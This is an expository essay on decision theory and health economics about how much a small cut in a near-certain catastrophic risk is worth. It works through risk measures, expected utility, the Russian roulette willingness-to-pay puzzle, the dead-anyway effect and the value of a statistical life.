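# Valuing small risk reductions when catastrophe is almost certain

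## Baseline risk and the ways to measure a small improvement

Decision theorists, moral philosophers and economists of health and safety all study how much it is worth to reduce a risk. Most of their work concerns dangers that are small to begin with, such as a road accident or the side effect of a drug. The question is harder when a disaster will probably happen whatever anyone does, and the best available action only slightly raises a low chance of survival.

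Suppose a threat will kill everyone with probability 99%, and an available action lowers this to 98%. One can describe the action as cutting the risk by about a hundredth or as doubling the chance of survival. Both descriptions are correct, but the second makes the action seem much more worthwhile.

### Measuring the change

The *baseline risk* is the probability of the catastrophe if nobody does anything further, in this case 99%. In a clinical trial, the term similarly means patients' risk without the new treatment, and *Assessing and reporting heterogeneity in treatment effects in clinical trials* recommends estimating it from the control group. A threat that would kill everyone at once has no control group, so the 99% has to rest on judgement.

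The *absolute risk reduction* is the fall in the probability of catastrophe, in percentage points. If the risk falls from 99% to 98%, the absolute reduction is one point. The *relative risk reduction* is that fall divided by the baseline risk, so here it is 1/99, or about 1%. The change looks larger when measured by the chance of survival, which rises from 1% to 2%. The *survival ratio*, which is the new chance of survival divided by the old one, is therefore 2.

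Two further measures use odds. The odds of survival are the chance of survival divided by the chance of catastrophe, so they start at 1 to 99 and rise to 2 to 98, which is 1 to 49. The *log odds* are the logarithm of the odds. In base 2, each doubling of the odds adds one unit, called a bit. The action raises the log odds from about −6.63 to about −5.61, a gain of just over one bit.

The table sets this case beside two others in which the risk also falls by one point.

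| | 99% to 98% | 50% to 49% | 1% to 0% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of survival | 1% to 2% | 50% to 51% | 99% to 100% |
| Absolute risk reduction | 1 point | 1 point | 1 point |
| Relative risk reduction | about 1% | 2% | 100% |
| Survival ratio | 2 | 1.02 | about 1.01 |
| Odds of survival | 1:99 to 1:49 | 1:1 to 51:49 | 99:1 to infinite |
| Gain in log odds | about 1.01 bits | about 0.06 bits | infinite |

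Going from 1% to 0% is by far the best of the three changes when measured by relative risk reduction, since it removes all the risk, while going from 99% to 98% is by far the best when measured by survival ratio. Both are larger in log odds than the change in the middle, which is part of the appeal of log odds as a goal for people whose plans will probably fail. Only the absolute reduction is the same for all three changes.

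Medical statisticians have long known that the relative risk reduction and the survival ratio can conflict. Both divide one probability by another, and they differ only in whether they count deaths or survivors. Mindel Sheps's *Shall We Count the Living or the Dead?* discussed the problem in 1958. *Death or survival, which you measure may affect conclusions* uses data on deaths after COVID-19 and finds that the choice can change which group of patients seems to gain most from a treatment. The absolute difference and the odds ratio do not have this problem. Cochrane (2022), a body that reviews medical evidence, makes the same point in its training material and adds that the odds ratio is the only one of the usual measures without a bound. This explains the infinite entry in the table, since a risk of exactly zero is infinitely far away in log odds, however close it is in percentage points.

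A ratio also does not show how large a change is in percentage points. *What's the Risk* gives the example of two studies, one comparing risks of 0.2% and 0.1% and the other comparing risks of 90% and 45%, which both yield a ratio of 2. Similarly, a plan that raises the chance of survival from 45% to 90% has the same survival ratio as the action against the 99% threat, although the improvement is 45 times as large in percentage points.

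Medicine has many examples of one-point reductions. *Relative risk reduction is not enough* (Zaitoon, Abdul-Ghani and DeFronzo, 2026) discusses a trial of the diabetes drug semaglutide. Over about sixteen months, 4.8% of patients on placebo had a heart attack or stroke or died of cardiovascular disease, against 3.8% of patients on the drug. The reduction was one percentage point, or about a fifth of the baseline, though the trial's margin of error included no effect at all. Doctors often take the reciprocal of the absolute reduction to get the "number needed to treat", which in this trial was about 100 patients for each event prevented. Any one-point reduction gives the same number, whether the baseline is 4.8% or 99%.

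The wording of a benefit can affect people's choices. Farmer, Freeman and colleagues (2026), in *The benefits of providing absolute rather than relative risks*, cite a study of hypothetical choices in which 57% of patients would take a medicine if they read its benefit in relative terms, but only 15% if they read it in absolute terms. In their own experiment, on the BBC's news site, some readers learned only that eating mushrooms was linked to a 50% lower risk of mild cognitive impairment. When these readers guessed the higher of the two actual risks, which was 19 in 100, half of them were off by at least 11 percentage points.

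When the baseline risk is small, the relative figure makes a small improvement look large. At a baseline of 99%, a one-point improvement is a relative reduction of only about 1%, so anyone who wants to promote the action will quote the survival ratio instead. One point off 99% may also feel small for a psychological reason. *Compassion Fade* reports earlier experiments by Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and others, in which people put a lower value on saving a life when it was set against a larger tragedy.

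### Expected utility and the linear result

To decide which measure tracks the worth of the action, we need an account of how to choose under uncertainty. The usual one is expected utility theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* introduces it with a walker who must decide whether to take an umbrella. She assigns each outcome a utility, a number that measures how much she prefers it: 10 for walking dry with free hands, 5 for walking dry with an umbrella to carry, and 0 for getting wet. The chance of rain is 60%. To find the *expected utility* of an act, she multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. Taking the umbrella gives 5 whatever the weather, and leaving it gives 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she should take it.

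Utilities must represent more than the order of the walker's preferences. If her utilities are 8, 4 and 2, she ranks the outcomes exactly as before, but leaving the umbrella now gives 4.4, against 4 for taking it. The advice depends on the relative sizes of the gaps between outcomes, so it stays the same if she changes the unit by multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or moves the zero point by adding a constant to all of them.

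For the threat, let *p* be the baseline risk, *r* the absolute risk reduction, *S* the utility of survival, and *C* the utility of the catastrophe. These terms leave out the cost of the action for now.

- Expected utility without the action: *pC* + (1 − *p*)*S*
- Expected utility with the action: (*p* − *r*)*C* + (1 − *p* + *r*)*S*
- Gain: *r*(*S* − *C*)

Subtracting the first line from the second cancels the baseline *p* and leaves the absolute risk reduction times the difference in value between survival and catastrophe. With *S* at 100 and *C* at 0, going from 99% to 98% raises expected utility from 1 to 2, going from 50% to 49% raises it from 50 to 51, and going from 1% to 0% raises it from 99 to 100. The percentage point is worth one unit each time, so the action is worth taking if it sacrifices less than one unit of utility elsewhere. In the first case the chance of survival doubles,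 but only from 1% to 2%.

The risk can be modeled as a random draw from an urn of 100 balls, where a black ball means everyone dies and a white ball means everyone lives. If the threat is 99%, 99 balls are black, and the action paints one of them white. If the threat is 1%, only one ball is black, and the action paints that one white. In both cases, the action matters only if the painted ball is drawn, which has a 1% chance of happening, and everyone then lives instead of dying.

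Axioms about preference support expected utility as the guide here better than the popular argument from long-run averages does. That argument relies on the fact that a gambler who repeats the same bet many times will very probably average close to its expected value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that many decisions come only once or a few times, and the objection seems decisive for a threat that kills everyone, since nobody would survive to repeat the bet. One of the axioms is the sure-thing principle, due to the statistician Leonard Savage. Under this principle, if two acts have the same result in some circumstances, a choice between them should depend only on the circumstances in which their results differ. In the urn, 99 of the balls have the same colour with or without the paint. Anyone who thinks that the paint is worth more in one urn than in the other is letting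 those 99 balls affect the judgement, which the principle rules out.

### What the linear result assumes

The result depends on three conditions: the value of survival does not change with the baseline risk, the action requires the same sacrifice in every case, and outcomes are weighted in strict proportion to their probability. People who disagree about small improvements mostly reject or refine one of these conditions.

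The value of survival could change with the baseline because a high risk may be evidence about the world that survivors would inherit. A country that survives a war with a 99% chance of annihilation may be a poor place to live. The danger may also continue, leaving survivors with less to look forward to. *High risk, low reward*, a philosophical paper on threats to humanity's existence, bases its main argument on that possibility. In the formula, *S* then falls as *p* rises, so a one-point reduction from a high baseline is worth less than the same reduction from a low one.

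In practice, a percentage point of risk reduction may not cost the same at every baseline, and evidence from medicine suggests that it may cost less at high ones. *NNTs and NNHs* (Root and Smeeth, 2017) notes that statins lower the risk of vascular events by about 20% across a wide range of patients. The same pill therefore lowers a ten-year risk of 1% by 0.2 points and a risk of 20% by 4 points. Zaitoon and colleagues likewise hold that relative effects generally carry over from one population to another better than absolute ones. If a safety measure worked like a statin and cut any risk by 1% of its starting level, it would remove 0.99 points from a 99% risk and 0.01 points from a 1% risk.

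But a baseline of 99% can also arise in a way that makes each percentage point of reduction very hard to achieve. If there were ten independent dangers, each with a 37% chance of killing everyone, the chance of surviving them all would be 0.63^10, or about 1%. Abolishing one of the dangers would be an enormous achievement, but it would raise this chance only to about 1.6%. If that danger were the only one, abolishing it would raise the chance of survival by 37 points. Which case applies depends on the threat, and there are no trials to consult for a threat to all of humanity. *High risk, low reward* grants that halving a risk of 20% may be harder than halving a risk of 2%, and for that reason also compares cuts of equal absolute size.

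Costs can also vary because a person who will probably die loses little by giving up money she would probably never spend. This affects her willingness to pay, which is the most she would give up for a stated reduction in risk.

People do not weigh probabilities in strict proportion. Pratt and Zeckhauser (1996), in *Willingness to Pay and the Distribution of Risk and Wealth*, describe a "certainty effect" in which people value a change more when it makes an outcome certain. For example, cutting a risk of death from 30% to 20% seems worth less to them than cutting it from 10% to zero. Maurice Allais found a similar pattern with money in 1953. Most people prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. Most also prefer $1 million for certain to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. In both choices, the safer option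 raises the chance of winning something by one percentage point. Most people give up that point when it would raise their chance from 10% to 11%, but not when it would raise it from 99% to 100%. No assignment of utilities to the three sums of money gives the preferred option the higher expected utility in both choices.

Many decision theorists treat this as a mistake, but the philosopher Lara Buchak does not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) presents her theory among the rivals to expected utility theory. On her theory, a rational person may also decide how much weight to give better outcomes relative to worse ones. Here she would multiply *S* − *C* by a function of the chance of survival, whereas expected utility theory multiplies it by the chance itself. For a cautious person, the function is lower than the chance and equals it only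 at certainty. If the function squares the chance, for example, and *S* is 100 and *C* is 0, the step from 1% to 2% survival is worth 0.03 units, the step from 50% to 51% is worth about 1 unit, and the step from 99% to 100% is worth about 2 units, some 66 times as much as the first step.

So a cautious person of this kind has a principled reason to care less about the 99% threat than the linear result implies. But this requires giving up the sure-thing principle, and critics of such theories argue that people who give it up will make plans they later have reason to abandon.

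### Near-certain disasters and unlikely ones

A small improvement on a near-certain disaster is easy to confuse with a small chance of disaster, because the figure 1% appears in both. If nobody acts, 1% is the chance that everyone survives the 99% threat and also the chance that everyone dies from the 1% threat.

Pratt and Zeckhauser illustrate the difference with two examples. A six-year-old girl will certainly die without an operation, which gives her some chance of living. A guardrail at a dangerous spot on a highway lowers the already tiny risk to each of a million drivers by one in a million. The girl is like the people under the 99% threat, and the drivers are like those under the 1% threat. Most everyday precautions resemble the guardrail, so the habits of thought people learn from them can mislead when disaster is likely. People can sensibly say of a remote danger that things will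 probably turn out well anyway. The fact that things will probably turn out badly anyway under the 99% threat is no better a reason to do nothing.

The outcome also will not show whether acting was sensible. Lowering a risk of death from 99% to 98% and lowering one from 1% to zero each prevent death in one case out of a hundred. After the first reduction, people will still die in 98 cases out of a hundred, and the effort will look futile. After the second, everyone will survive, but the effort will look unnecessary because they would have survived in 99 cases out of a hundred without it.

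## What one person should pay: the Russian roulette problem

Cutting a 99% risk of death by one percentage point adds as much expected utility as cutting a 1% risk by one point, but the two cuts need not be worth the same amount of money. A person who will probably die is giving up money she would probably never spend. A puzzle about Russian roulette illustrates how much more the person at higher risk should pay.

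### Zeckhauser's problem

Captors force a woman to play one round of Russian roulette with a six-chamber revolver, but first offer to remove one bullet for a price. Should she pay more if the gun holds four bullets, or if it holds only one? The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published the problem in 1979 and credited it to the economist Richard Zeckhauser. They wrote that most people feel they would pay much more to remove the only bullet. Pratt and Zeckhauser hold that a rational player should pay more to remove one of the four, because the other three give her an even chance of dying whatever she pays, and her money will be worth less to her if she dies.

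A second version compares removing one bullet of four with removing both bullets of two. In *Another Rationality Test*, a 2011 post on the blog The Big Questions, the economist Steve Landsburg argues that the player should pay exactly the same for either, assuming she has no heirs she cares about and money is therefore worthless to her once she is dead. It seems natural to pay about twice as much to remove the pair, because that lowers the risk of death from one third to zero, while removing one of four lowers it only from two thirds to one half.

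His argument uses two other games. The first replaces the six-chamber gun and its two bullets with a three-chamber gun and one bullet. The player still faces a one-in-three risk and can pay to remove all of it, so her price should stay the same. In the second game, the captors toss a coin, shoot her at once if it lands tails, and make her play with the three-chamber gun if it lands heads. She has to name her price before the toss. If the coin lands tails, her price makes no difference to her, because she will be dead and her money useless. If it lands heads, she is back in the three-chamber game, so her price should again stay the same. But this second game is equivalent to playing with a six-chamber gun that holds four bullets, only one of which she can pay to remove. The other three bullets kill her half the time, and otherwise she faces three chambers with one bullet among them.

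Landsburg admits that he failed his own test at first. Many of his readers stood by the intuitive answer, and one defended it with a mistaken calculation. This reader reasoned that if a player's life is worth *V*, removing one bullet of four raises her prospects from *V*/3 to *V*/2 minus the payment. But with three bullets still in the gun, she has only a one-in-two chance of surviving to miss the money, so the reader should have halved the payment too. Landsburg replied that a player who removes both of two bullets is sure to miss the money she pays, while one who removes one of four may not live to miss it.

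### Willingness to pay when money is worthless after death

The argument generalises to any risk. Let *p* be the baseline risk, *r* the absolute risk reduction, *w* the player's wealth and *u*(*w*) the utility of being alive with that wealth. Death has a utility of zero however much money she has. Her willingness to pay, *m*, is the payment that leaves her exactly as well off as if she had refused the offer:

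(1 − *p*)*u*(*w*) = (1 − *p* + *r*)*u*(*w* − *m*)

On the left, she keeps her wealth and takes her chances. On the right, she has a better chance of living but will live with less. Rearranging the equation gives

*u*(*w* − *m*) / *u*(*w*) = (1 − *p*) / (1 − *p* + *r*)

The right-hand side is the old chance of survival divided by the new one, which is the reciprocal of the survival ratio. Her willingness to pay therefore depends on the risk only through the survival ratio. Going from four bullets to three raises her chance of survival from a third to a half, and from two to none raises it from two-thirds to one. Both ratios are 1.5. Going from one bullet to none gives a ratio of only 1.2.

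Suppose, for example, that *u* is the square root of wealth, a common way to represent someone who gets less from each additional dollar. If an offer doubles her chance of survival, she can pay until the utility of her life falls by half, which happens when she has given up three-quarters of her wealth.

| Change in the risk | Chance of survival | Survival ratio | Willingness to pay, as a share of wealth |
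|---|---|---|---|
| Four bullets to three | 1/3 to 1/2 | 1.5 | 56% |
| Two bullets to none | 2/3 to 1 | 1.5 | 56% |
| One bullet to none | 5/6 to 1 | 1.2 | 31% |
| 99% to 98% | 1% to 2% | 2 | 75% |
| 50% to 49% | 50% to 51% | 1.02 | 4% |
| 1% to 0% | 99% to 100% | 1.01 | 2% |

Pratt and Zeckhauser call this the *dead-anyway effect*: people at high risk will pay more for a given reduction in risk, because they probably won't live to spend the money they keep. On their account, someone with a fatal disease may rationally spend nearly everything she has on a small chance of a cure.

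This is consistent with the linear result, on which a percentage point has the same value at every baseline. If her wealth is 100, being alive with all of it has a utility of 10, so each one-point cut in the table adds 0.1 to her expected utility. At 99% risk, paying 75 lowers the utility of her life from 10 to 5, but she has only a 2% chance of being alive to feel that loss, so her expected loss is 0.1. At 1% risk, paying 2 lowers the utility of her life by only 0.1, and she is certain to feel that loss because the risk is gone. She would pay more at 99% risk, even though the benefit is the same, because she will probably not be alive to miss the money.

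This discount does not apply to a sacrifice that she would feel even if she died. If the captors demanded pain before the game instead of money, she would have no reason to endure more of it to remove one bullet of four than to remove the only bullet, and she should endure twice as much to remove two.

The exact figures also depend on how much better or worse than death it is to be alive with no money. With the square root alone, the two are equally bad. Adding a constant to every utility, including that of death, changes no decision, but adding one only to the utilities of being alive changes her preferences. Suppose her utility when alive is 10 plus the square root of her wealth, which is 100. For a one-point cut in risk, she would now pay everything she has at 99% risk, about 8% of her wealth at 50% and about 4% at 1%. If she thought destitution worse than death, she would pay less than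 with the square root alone. Subtracting 5 from the square root, for instance, lowers her payment at 99% risk from 75% of her wealth to 44%. In all these variants, she would still pay the same amount for two offers with the same survival ratio.

Some of Landsburg's readers said they would pay everything they had in both of his cases. The formula also allows this answer. Both offers have a survival ratio of 1.5, so she should give up everything for either if life without money is at least two-thirds as good as her present life, on a scale where death is zero.

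### Heirs and large payments

Most people do care what happens to their money after they die. Pratt and Zeckhauser's general equation allows for this by adding a second function, written here as *d*(*w*), for the utility of dying and leaving wealth *w* behind:

(1 − *p* + *r*)*u*(*w* − *m*) + (*p* − *r*)*d*(*w* − *m*) = (1 − *p*)*u*(*w*) + *p* *d*(*w*)

If *d* is zero at every level of wealth, this reduces to the earlier formula. In the worked example, *d* is the natural logarithm of wealth and *u* is 10 plus five times that logarithm. At any given level of wealth, an extra dollar therefore matters five times as much to a living person as to a dead one. Someone with a wealth of 50 who can cut her risk of death from 25% to 18.75% would pay up to 15.7, a little under a third of what she has.

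With the same two functions, the dead-anyway effect is much weaker than before. Cutting the risk by one percentage point is worth about 21% of her wealth when the baseline risk is 99%, 8% when it is 50% and 5% when it is 1%. She would pay about four times as much at the highest risk as at the lowest, compared with nearly forty times as much with the square root.

Heirs also change the answer to the roulette problem. With these functions, she would pay 82% of her wealth to remove both bullets of two, 76% to remove one of four and 57% to remove the only bullet. A player who cares about her heirs therefore has an ordinary reason to pay somewhat more to remove both bullets of two than one of four, as most people say they would, though far less than twice as much. Landsburg's exact equality holds only if money is worthless after death. The answer to the first version is more robust, because removing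 one bullet of four is still worth more to her than removing the only bullet.

At one extreme, an extra dollar matters as much to her if she dies as if she lives, so removing a bullet is worth the same to her however many others are in the gun. Pratt and Zeckhauser mention this case but consider it probably unrealistic. A catastrophe that kills everyone is the opposite extreme, because it kills her heirs too. Landsburg's assumption is rather artificial for a kidnapped woman with a family, but it fits such a catastrophe well.

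A second effect, which Pratt and Zeckhauser call the *high-payment effect*, works against the dead-anyway effect. As a person spends more on safety, she has less money left, so each further dollar is harder to give up. With the square-root function, someone at 99% risk would give up 75% of her wealth to reduce the risk by one percentage point, but only another 14% of her original wealth for a second point. Pratt and Zeckhauser use this effect to explain why a community near a toxic waste dump might pay $1 million to remove a risk of 0.1 expected deaths, while a typical resident who faced all of that risk alone would be unlikely to pay that much.

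To see which effect is stronger, they compare one person facing certain death with the same danger spread over a hundred people, each with a 1% risk. If a measure cuts the risk by a quarter, their functions imply that the one person would pay about 48 of her 50 units of wealth, while the hundred would pay about 0.64 each, or 64 in total. If the measure cuts the risk by only a tenth, she would pay 42 and the hundred together about 26. The dead-anyway effect is thus relatively stronger when the baseline risk is high and the improvement is small, as in a near-certain disaster with only slight remedies.

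Individuals would pay these sums from their own money, and a government that spends everyone's money has reasons not to use the same amounts.

### Annuities and life insurance

The dead-anyway effect depends on money going to waste when its owner dies, and insurance can prevent some of that waste. Breyer and Felder (2005), in *Mortality Risk and the Value of a Statistical Life*, worked out what happens when people can buy annuities, which pay out only to survivors, and life insurance, which pays out only on death.

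Suppose a person has no insurance and no interest in leaving a bequest. For a very small cut in risk, her willingness to pay per unit of risk is *u*/*u′* divided by her chance of survival, where *u′* is the utility of one more dollar. Halving her chance of survival doubles her willingness to pay, which is the dead-anyway effect in its simplest form.

Breyer and Felder find that even if she can buy a fair annuity, she will pay more for a cut in risk when her baseline risk is higher. If many people with a 1% chance of survival each put 100 into a pool, about one in a hundred will live, and each survivor will collect about 10,000. No one's money is wasted, but the lower her chance of living, the more the annuity will pay her if she lives, and a person who expects to be rich gives up money more easily. With the square-root function and no other income, she would pay 50% of her wealth for a one-percentage-point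 cut in risk at 99% risk, about 2% at 50% and 1% at 1%. She would pay less than someone without insurance, but the amount still rises steeply with the baseline risk.

The calculation assumes that the annuity is repriced when the risk changes. Breyer and Felder consider this the right assumption for public policy, but concede that survey respondents are unlikely to think of it. A shared threat is a harder problem, because the pool works only if some members die while others live. If the threat kills either everyone or no one, any survivors have no forfeited money to collect, and each can get back only what she put in. The case without insurance is therefore the relevant one for such a threat.

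Bequests can reverse the result. Consider a parent with a good salary, few savings and no life insurance. If she lives, she will have her savings and future earnings, but if she dies, her children will have only the savings. An extra dollar may then matter more if she dies, and whatever she spends on safety leaves less for her children. In that case, the more likely she is to die, the less she will pay for each point of risk reduction. Breyer and Felder call this the *constrained-bequest effect*. With the functions in Pratt and Zeckhauser's example, the effect begins when she would have more than five times as much money alive as dead. Pratt and Zeckhauser had acknowledged in a footnote that losing a breadwinner's income could make money more valuable after death.

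Life insurance does not restore the original result for such a parent. If cover were fairly priced, she would buy it, and her premium would rise with her risk of death. A high risk would therefore make her poorer and less willing to pay for safety, whereas it makes a buyer of annuities richer if she lives.

The evidence on actual willingness to pay is mixed. Breyer and Felder cite a 1987 questionnaire study by Smith and Desvousges in which people mostly offered more for a given cut in risk when the baseline risk was smaller, which is the reverse of the dead-anyway effect. They also cite Breyer and Grabka, who found in a large panel survey that age and recent hospital stays had no significant effect on how much people valued extra wealth. Breyer and Felder suggest pensions as one explanation, since pension income stops at death and cannot go to heirs.

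However, findings of this kind provide little evidence about a 99% threat. In the simple formula, raising the baseline risk from one in a thousand to one in a hundred increases willingness to pay per unit of risk by less than 1%, a change too small for any questionnaire to detect. The effect becomes large only when death is likely. The constrained-bequest effect depends on heirs outliving the person who pays, so it cannot reverse the result for a threat that would also kill the heirs.

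### What people say they would pay

The larger bids at small baselines may have a psychological cause as well as a financial one. In *An investigation of the rationality of consumer valuations of multiple health risks*, Viscusi, Magat and Huber (1987) surveyed more than 1,500 consumers about the dangers of an insecticide and a toilet bowl cleaner. People valued further reductions less as the reduction already on offer grew, but they would pay a premium to eliminate one of the risks completely, with no clear sign of a further premium for eliminating several. The dead-anyway effect cannot explain the premium, because it makes removing the last bit of risk worth slightly less than removing the bits before it.

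Kahneman and Tversky, who named the certainty effect, demonstrated it with hypothetical sums of money. In their version of Allais's problem, 82% of people chose 2,400 Israeli pounds for certain over a gamble with a 33% chance of 2,500, a 66% chance of 2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. The same people then chose between a 33% chance of 2,500 and a 34% chance of 2,400, and 83% chose the 2,500 gamble. The second problem is the first with a 66% chance of 2,400 removed from both options. Yet 61% of the group made the majority choice both times, which violates the sure-thing principle.

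Another of Kahneman and Tversky's pairs of choices is closer to the roulette problem. In the first choice, 80% of people preferred 3,000 for certain to an 80% chance of 4,000. When they divided both chances by four, 65% preferred a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000.

A player who pays to remove both of two bullets is likewise choosing a certain but poorer life over a two-in-three chance of a richer one. Halving both chances gives her a choice between a one-in-two chance of the poorer life and a one-in-three chance of the richer one, the same choice she faces when she can pay to remove one of four bullets. If she would pay more to remove both of two bullets than one of four, then at some price she will choose the poorer life in the first case and the smaller chance of the richer life in the second. This is the same reversal as in the experiment, and Landsburg's argument exposes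 it with the coin toss.

Choices about prizes of a few thousand pounds may be a poor guide to choices about death. *A shocking experiment* notes that the evidence for such patterns comes mainly from studies in which people could win money or get nothing, and people may treat gambles differently when a loss is likely.

### Whether the common answer can be rational

Perhaps most people are making a mistake. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey, who wrote about the second version in 1988, accepted that the two offers deserve the same payment and blamed people's preference for one over the other on a lack of nerve rather than a lack of intelligence. Others have looked for a theory under which a sensible person with no heirs could still pay more to remove the pair.

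Lara Buchak's theory looks like a natural candidate, since it lets a cautious person give extra weight to the last steps towards certainty. Surprisingly, squaring the chance of survival, which has that effect, does nothing for the common answer. It squares both sides' chances in the formula:

(1 − *p*)²*u*(*w*) = (1 − *p* + *r*)²*u*(*w* − *m*)

As before, only the survival ratio matters. With the square-root function, she would pay 80% of her wealth to remove one bullet of four, and the same to remove both of two. She would pay 94% to go from 1% to 2% survival, compared with 4% to go from 99% to 100%. Squaring the survival probability reduces the weight on a slim chance of living, but it also reduces the weight on the payment, since she is poorer only if she lives.

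The weights must rise more sharply near certainty to produce the common answer. Suppose she gives a chance *s* of survival the weight *s*/(2 − *s*). The weights are then 0.2 for a one-in-three chance, 1/3 for one in two, 1/2 for two in three, and 1 for certainty. Removing both of two bullets doubles the weight, while removing one of four multiplies it by only 1.67. She would pay 75% of her wealth to remove the pair and 64% to remove the single bullet.

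These weights justify the common answer to the second version but not to the first, since she would pay only 49% to remove the only bullet. She would need a much stronger preference for certainty to pay more for removing the only bullet than for removing one of four. The weight *s*/(5 − 4*s*) is steep enough, but it treats a five-in-six chance of living as only half as good as being sure to live, which is a great deal of caution to build into a theory of rational choice.

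A different defence keeps expected utility but redescribes the outcomes. If the player refuses to buy both of two bullets and dies, her money would certainly have saved her. If she refuses to buy one of four and dies, there is only a one in four chance that it was the bullet that killed her. She cannot regret her choice once she is dead, but she may dread dying through her own stinginess, or mind that others will remember her that way. "Dying after refusing certain safety" is then a worse outcome than "dying in a game that was probably lost". She may also value her life more after surviving a large risk than after surviving a small one. If the outcomes differ in these ways, Landsburg's argument from a chain of games fails, because the games no longer lead to the same results.

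Feelings of this kind can be real, and a theory of choice should allow for them. But if someone may describe one outcome as two whenever her choices conflict, she can make any set of choices consistent, and expected utility theory then rules out nothing. The finer descriptions help only if she would stand by them on reflection, for example by agreeing that avoiding a death people would blame on her is worth a good deal of money.

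Another argument comes from *dynamic choice*, the study of decisions that people make in stages. Suppose the player with the weights *s*/(2 − *s*) is in the game with the coin. Before the toss, the captors offer to remove the bullet from the three-chamber gun for 70% of her wealth, payable only if the coin lands heads. She refuses, because she would then pay at most 64%. The coin lands heads, and they repeat the offer. She now faces a one-in-three risk that she can remove entirely, and she would pay up to 75% to do so, so she accepts. She has learned nothing that she did not allow for when she refused, since her refusal mattered only if the coin landed heads.

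The captors can profit from this. Before the toss, she would pay a small fee to ban herself from buying later at 70%. After heads, she would pay another to lift the ban. She then buys the bullet anyway and ends up two fees poorer than if she had accepted the first offer.

Defenders of Buchak's theory can answer that a rational person makes a plan and keeps to it. A player who keeps to her plan will not pay a second fee. But she will also have to turn down guaranteed safety at a price she now thinks is well worth paying.

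## What a society should pay

Governments pay to treat people who will probably die, and they make safety rules that lower an already small risk for many people. Economists designed the usual measure of the benefit with safety rules in mind.

### The value of a statistical life

Suppose a measure lowers the risk of death for each of 10,000 people by 1 in 10,000. On average, one fewer of them will die, though nobody can tell which one. If each person would pay €200 for the measure, together they would pay €2 million to prevent one death. *Valuation of Mortality Risk Attributable to Climate Change* uses this example to explain the *value of a statistical life*, which is willingness to pay for a small cut in the risk of death divided by the size of the cut, here €200 / 0.0001 = €2 million. It is a rate of exchange between money and small risks, not the amount a person would accept in return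 for certain death.

Regulators in the United States value a statistical life at about $10 million, according to Hammitt (2020) in *Valuing mortality risk in the time of COVID-19*. This implies that an average American would pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying this year.

Estimates of the value of a statistical life come from surveys and from the extra wages that workers demand for dangerous jobs. The surveys have a serious weakness because people's answers often do not reflect the size of the cut in risk. *Valuing non-marginal changes in mortality and morbidity risk* (Herrera-Araujo, Rheinberger and Hammitt, 2022) cites a review of 405 studies, fewer than 20% of which found that people would pay even somewhat more for a larger cut. If people offer €200 whether the cut is 1 or 2 in 10,000, the estimate is €2 million or €1 million depending on which cut the survey asked about.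 People understand cuts of whole percentage points better, but their answers about such large cuts do not directly give the value of a statistical life.

### Why the figure cannot be multiplied up

If a life is valued at $10 million, cutting the risk of death by one percentage point is worth $100,000 to each person. Jones (2025) points out in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* that this is more than a year's average income in the United States, about $85,000. A cut of ten points would be worth $1 million a person, which most people could not pay.

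Simple multiplication assumes that a person gives up the hundredth thousand dollars as easily as the first. It also ignores the baseline risk, which raises willingness to pay through the dead-anyway effect. Hammitt derives a formula that allows for both. If the value of a statistical life rises in proportion to wealth, and money is worthless after death, a person who has paid as much as she is willing to pay will have this much left:

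*w* / (survival ratio)^*k*, where *k* = (1 − *p*)*V*/*w*

Here *w* is her wealth, *p* is the baseline risk and *V* is the value of a statistical life at that baseline. With wealth of $60,000, a baseline risk of 1% and a *V* of $10 million, *k* is 165. She would therefore pay much of her wealth for even a small rise in the survival ratio.

The table compares the formula with simple multiplication. The last column shows the results if the value of a statistical life falls much faster as she gets poorer, in proportion to the cube of her wealth. The figures for a 99% risk come from extending Hammitt's formula to a case he does not calculate.

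| Baseline risk | Cut in risk | Simple multiplication | Willingness to pay | Willingness to pay, if more sensitive to wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 points | $1,000 | $992 | $976 |
| 1% | 0.1 points | $10,000 | $9,210 | $8,040 |
| 1% | 1 point | $100,000 | $48,600 | $31,100 |
| 50% | 1 point | $100,000 | $57,700 | $38,100 |
| 99% | 1 point | $100,000 | almost $60,000 | about $56,000 |

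Hammitt concludes that simple multiplication works well until the payment takes a substantial share of income. Its result is 1% too high for a risk reduction of 1 in 10,000, about 9% too high for 1 in 1,000, and more than twice the true figure for 1 in 100.

He doubts that a household with $60,000 would pay $48,600 to remove a 1% risk. American households with about that income spend $54,000 a year, including $18,600 on housing and $7,200 on food. People may refuse to spend more than a fixed part of their budget on health and safety, and if so, the standard model overestimates what they would pay. Or the model may be right, and people would exhaust their resources to reduce their risk by this much. Studies attribute more than 60% of personal bankruptcies in the United States to medical spending, which suggests that some do.

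The limit is less severe if people can spread the payment over time. Someone who pays $100,000 over twenty years gives up $5,000 a year, about 6% of an average income. Those dollars are easier to spare than the last few thousand of a single year's income.

### Statistical and identified lives

Pratt and Zeckhauser took their example of the girl who needs an operation from the economist Thomas Schelling. He observed in 1968 that many strangers will mail small change to save her, but few people will donate if, without a sales tax, a hospital system will deteriorate and slightly more patients will die. The girl is an *identified life*, and the patients are *statistical lives*.

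Hammitt and Treich (2007), in *Statistical vs. Identified Lives in Benefit-Cost Analysis*, distinguish statistical from identified lives by what people know about the risk. Lives are statistical when nobody knows how the risk differs from person to person, and they become identified as people learn this. That information alone can reverse the result of a cost-benefit analysis.

Suppose two people each have $100,000, no heirs and no other risk of death, and value money in proportion to its amount. A project would pay each of them $40,000 but raise their risk of death by an average of 25 percentage points. If they think they share the risk equally, each would accept it for $33,333, so the project passes. If they learn that one of them bears a 50% risk and the other none, the person at risk demands $100,000 and the other nothing. The average demand is now $50,000, and the project fails. The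 average chance of survival is 75% in both cases, and the average expected utility is also the same. If one of them were certain to die, no sum would be enough for that person. The philosopher John Broome raised this paradox in 1978, arguing that merely learning the victim's name should not change what society does.

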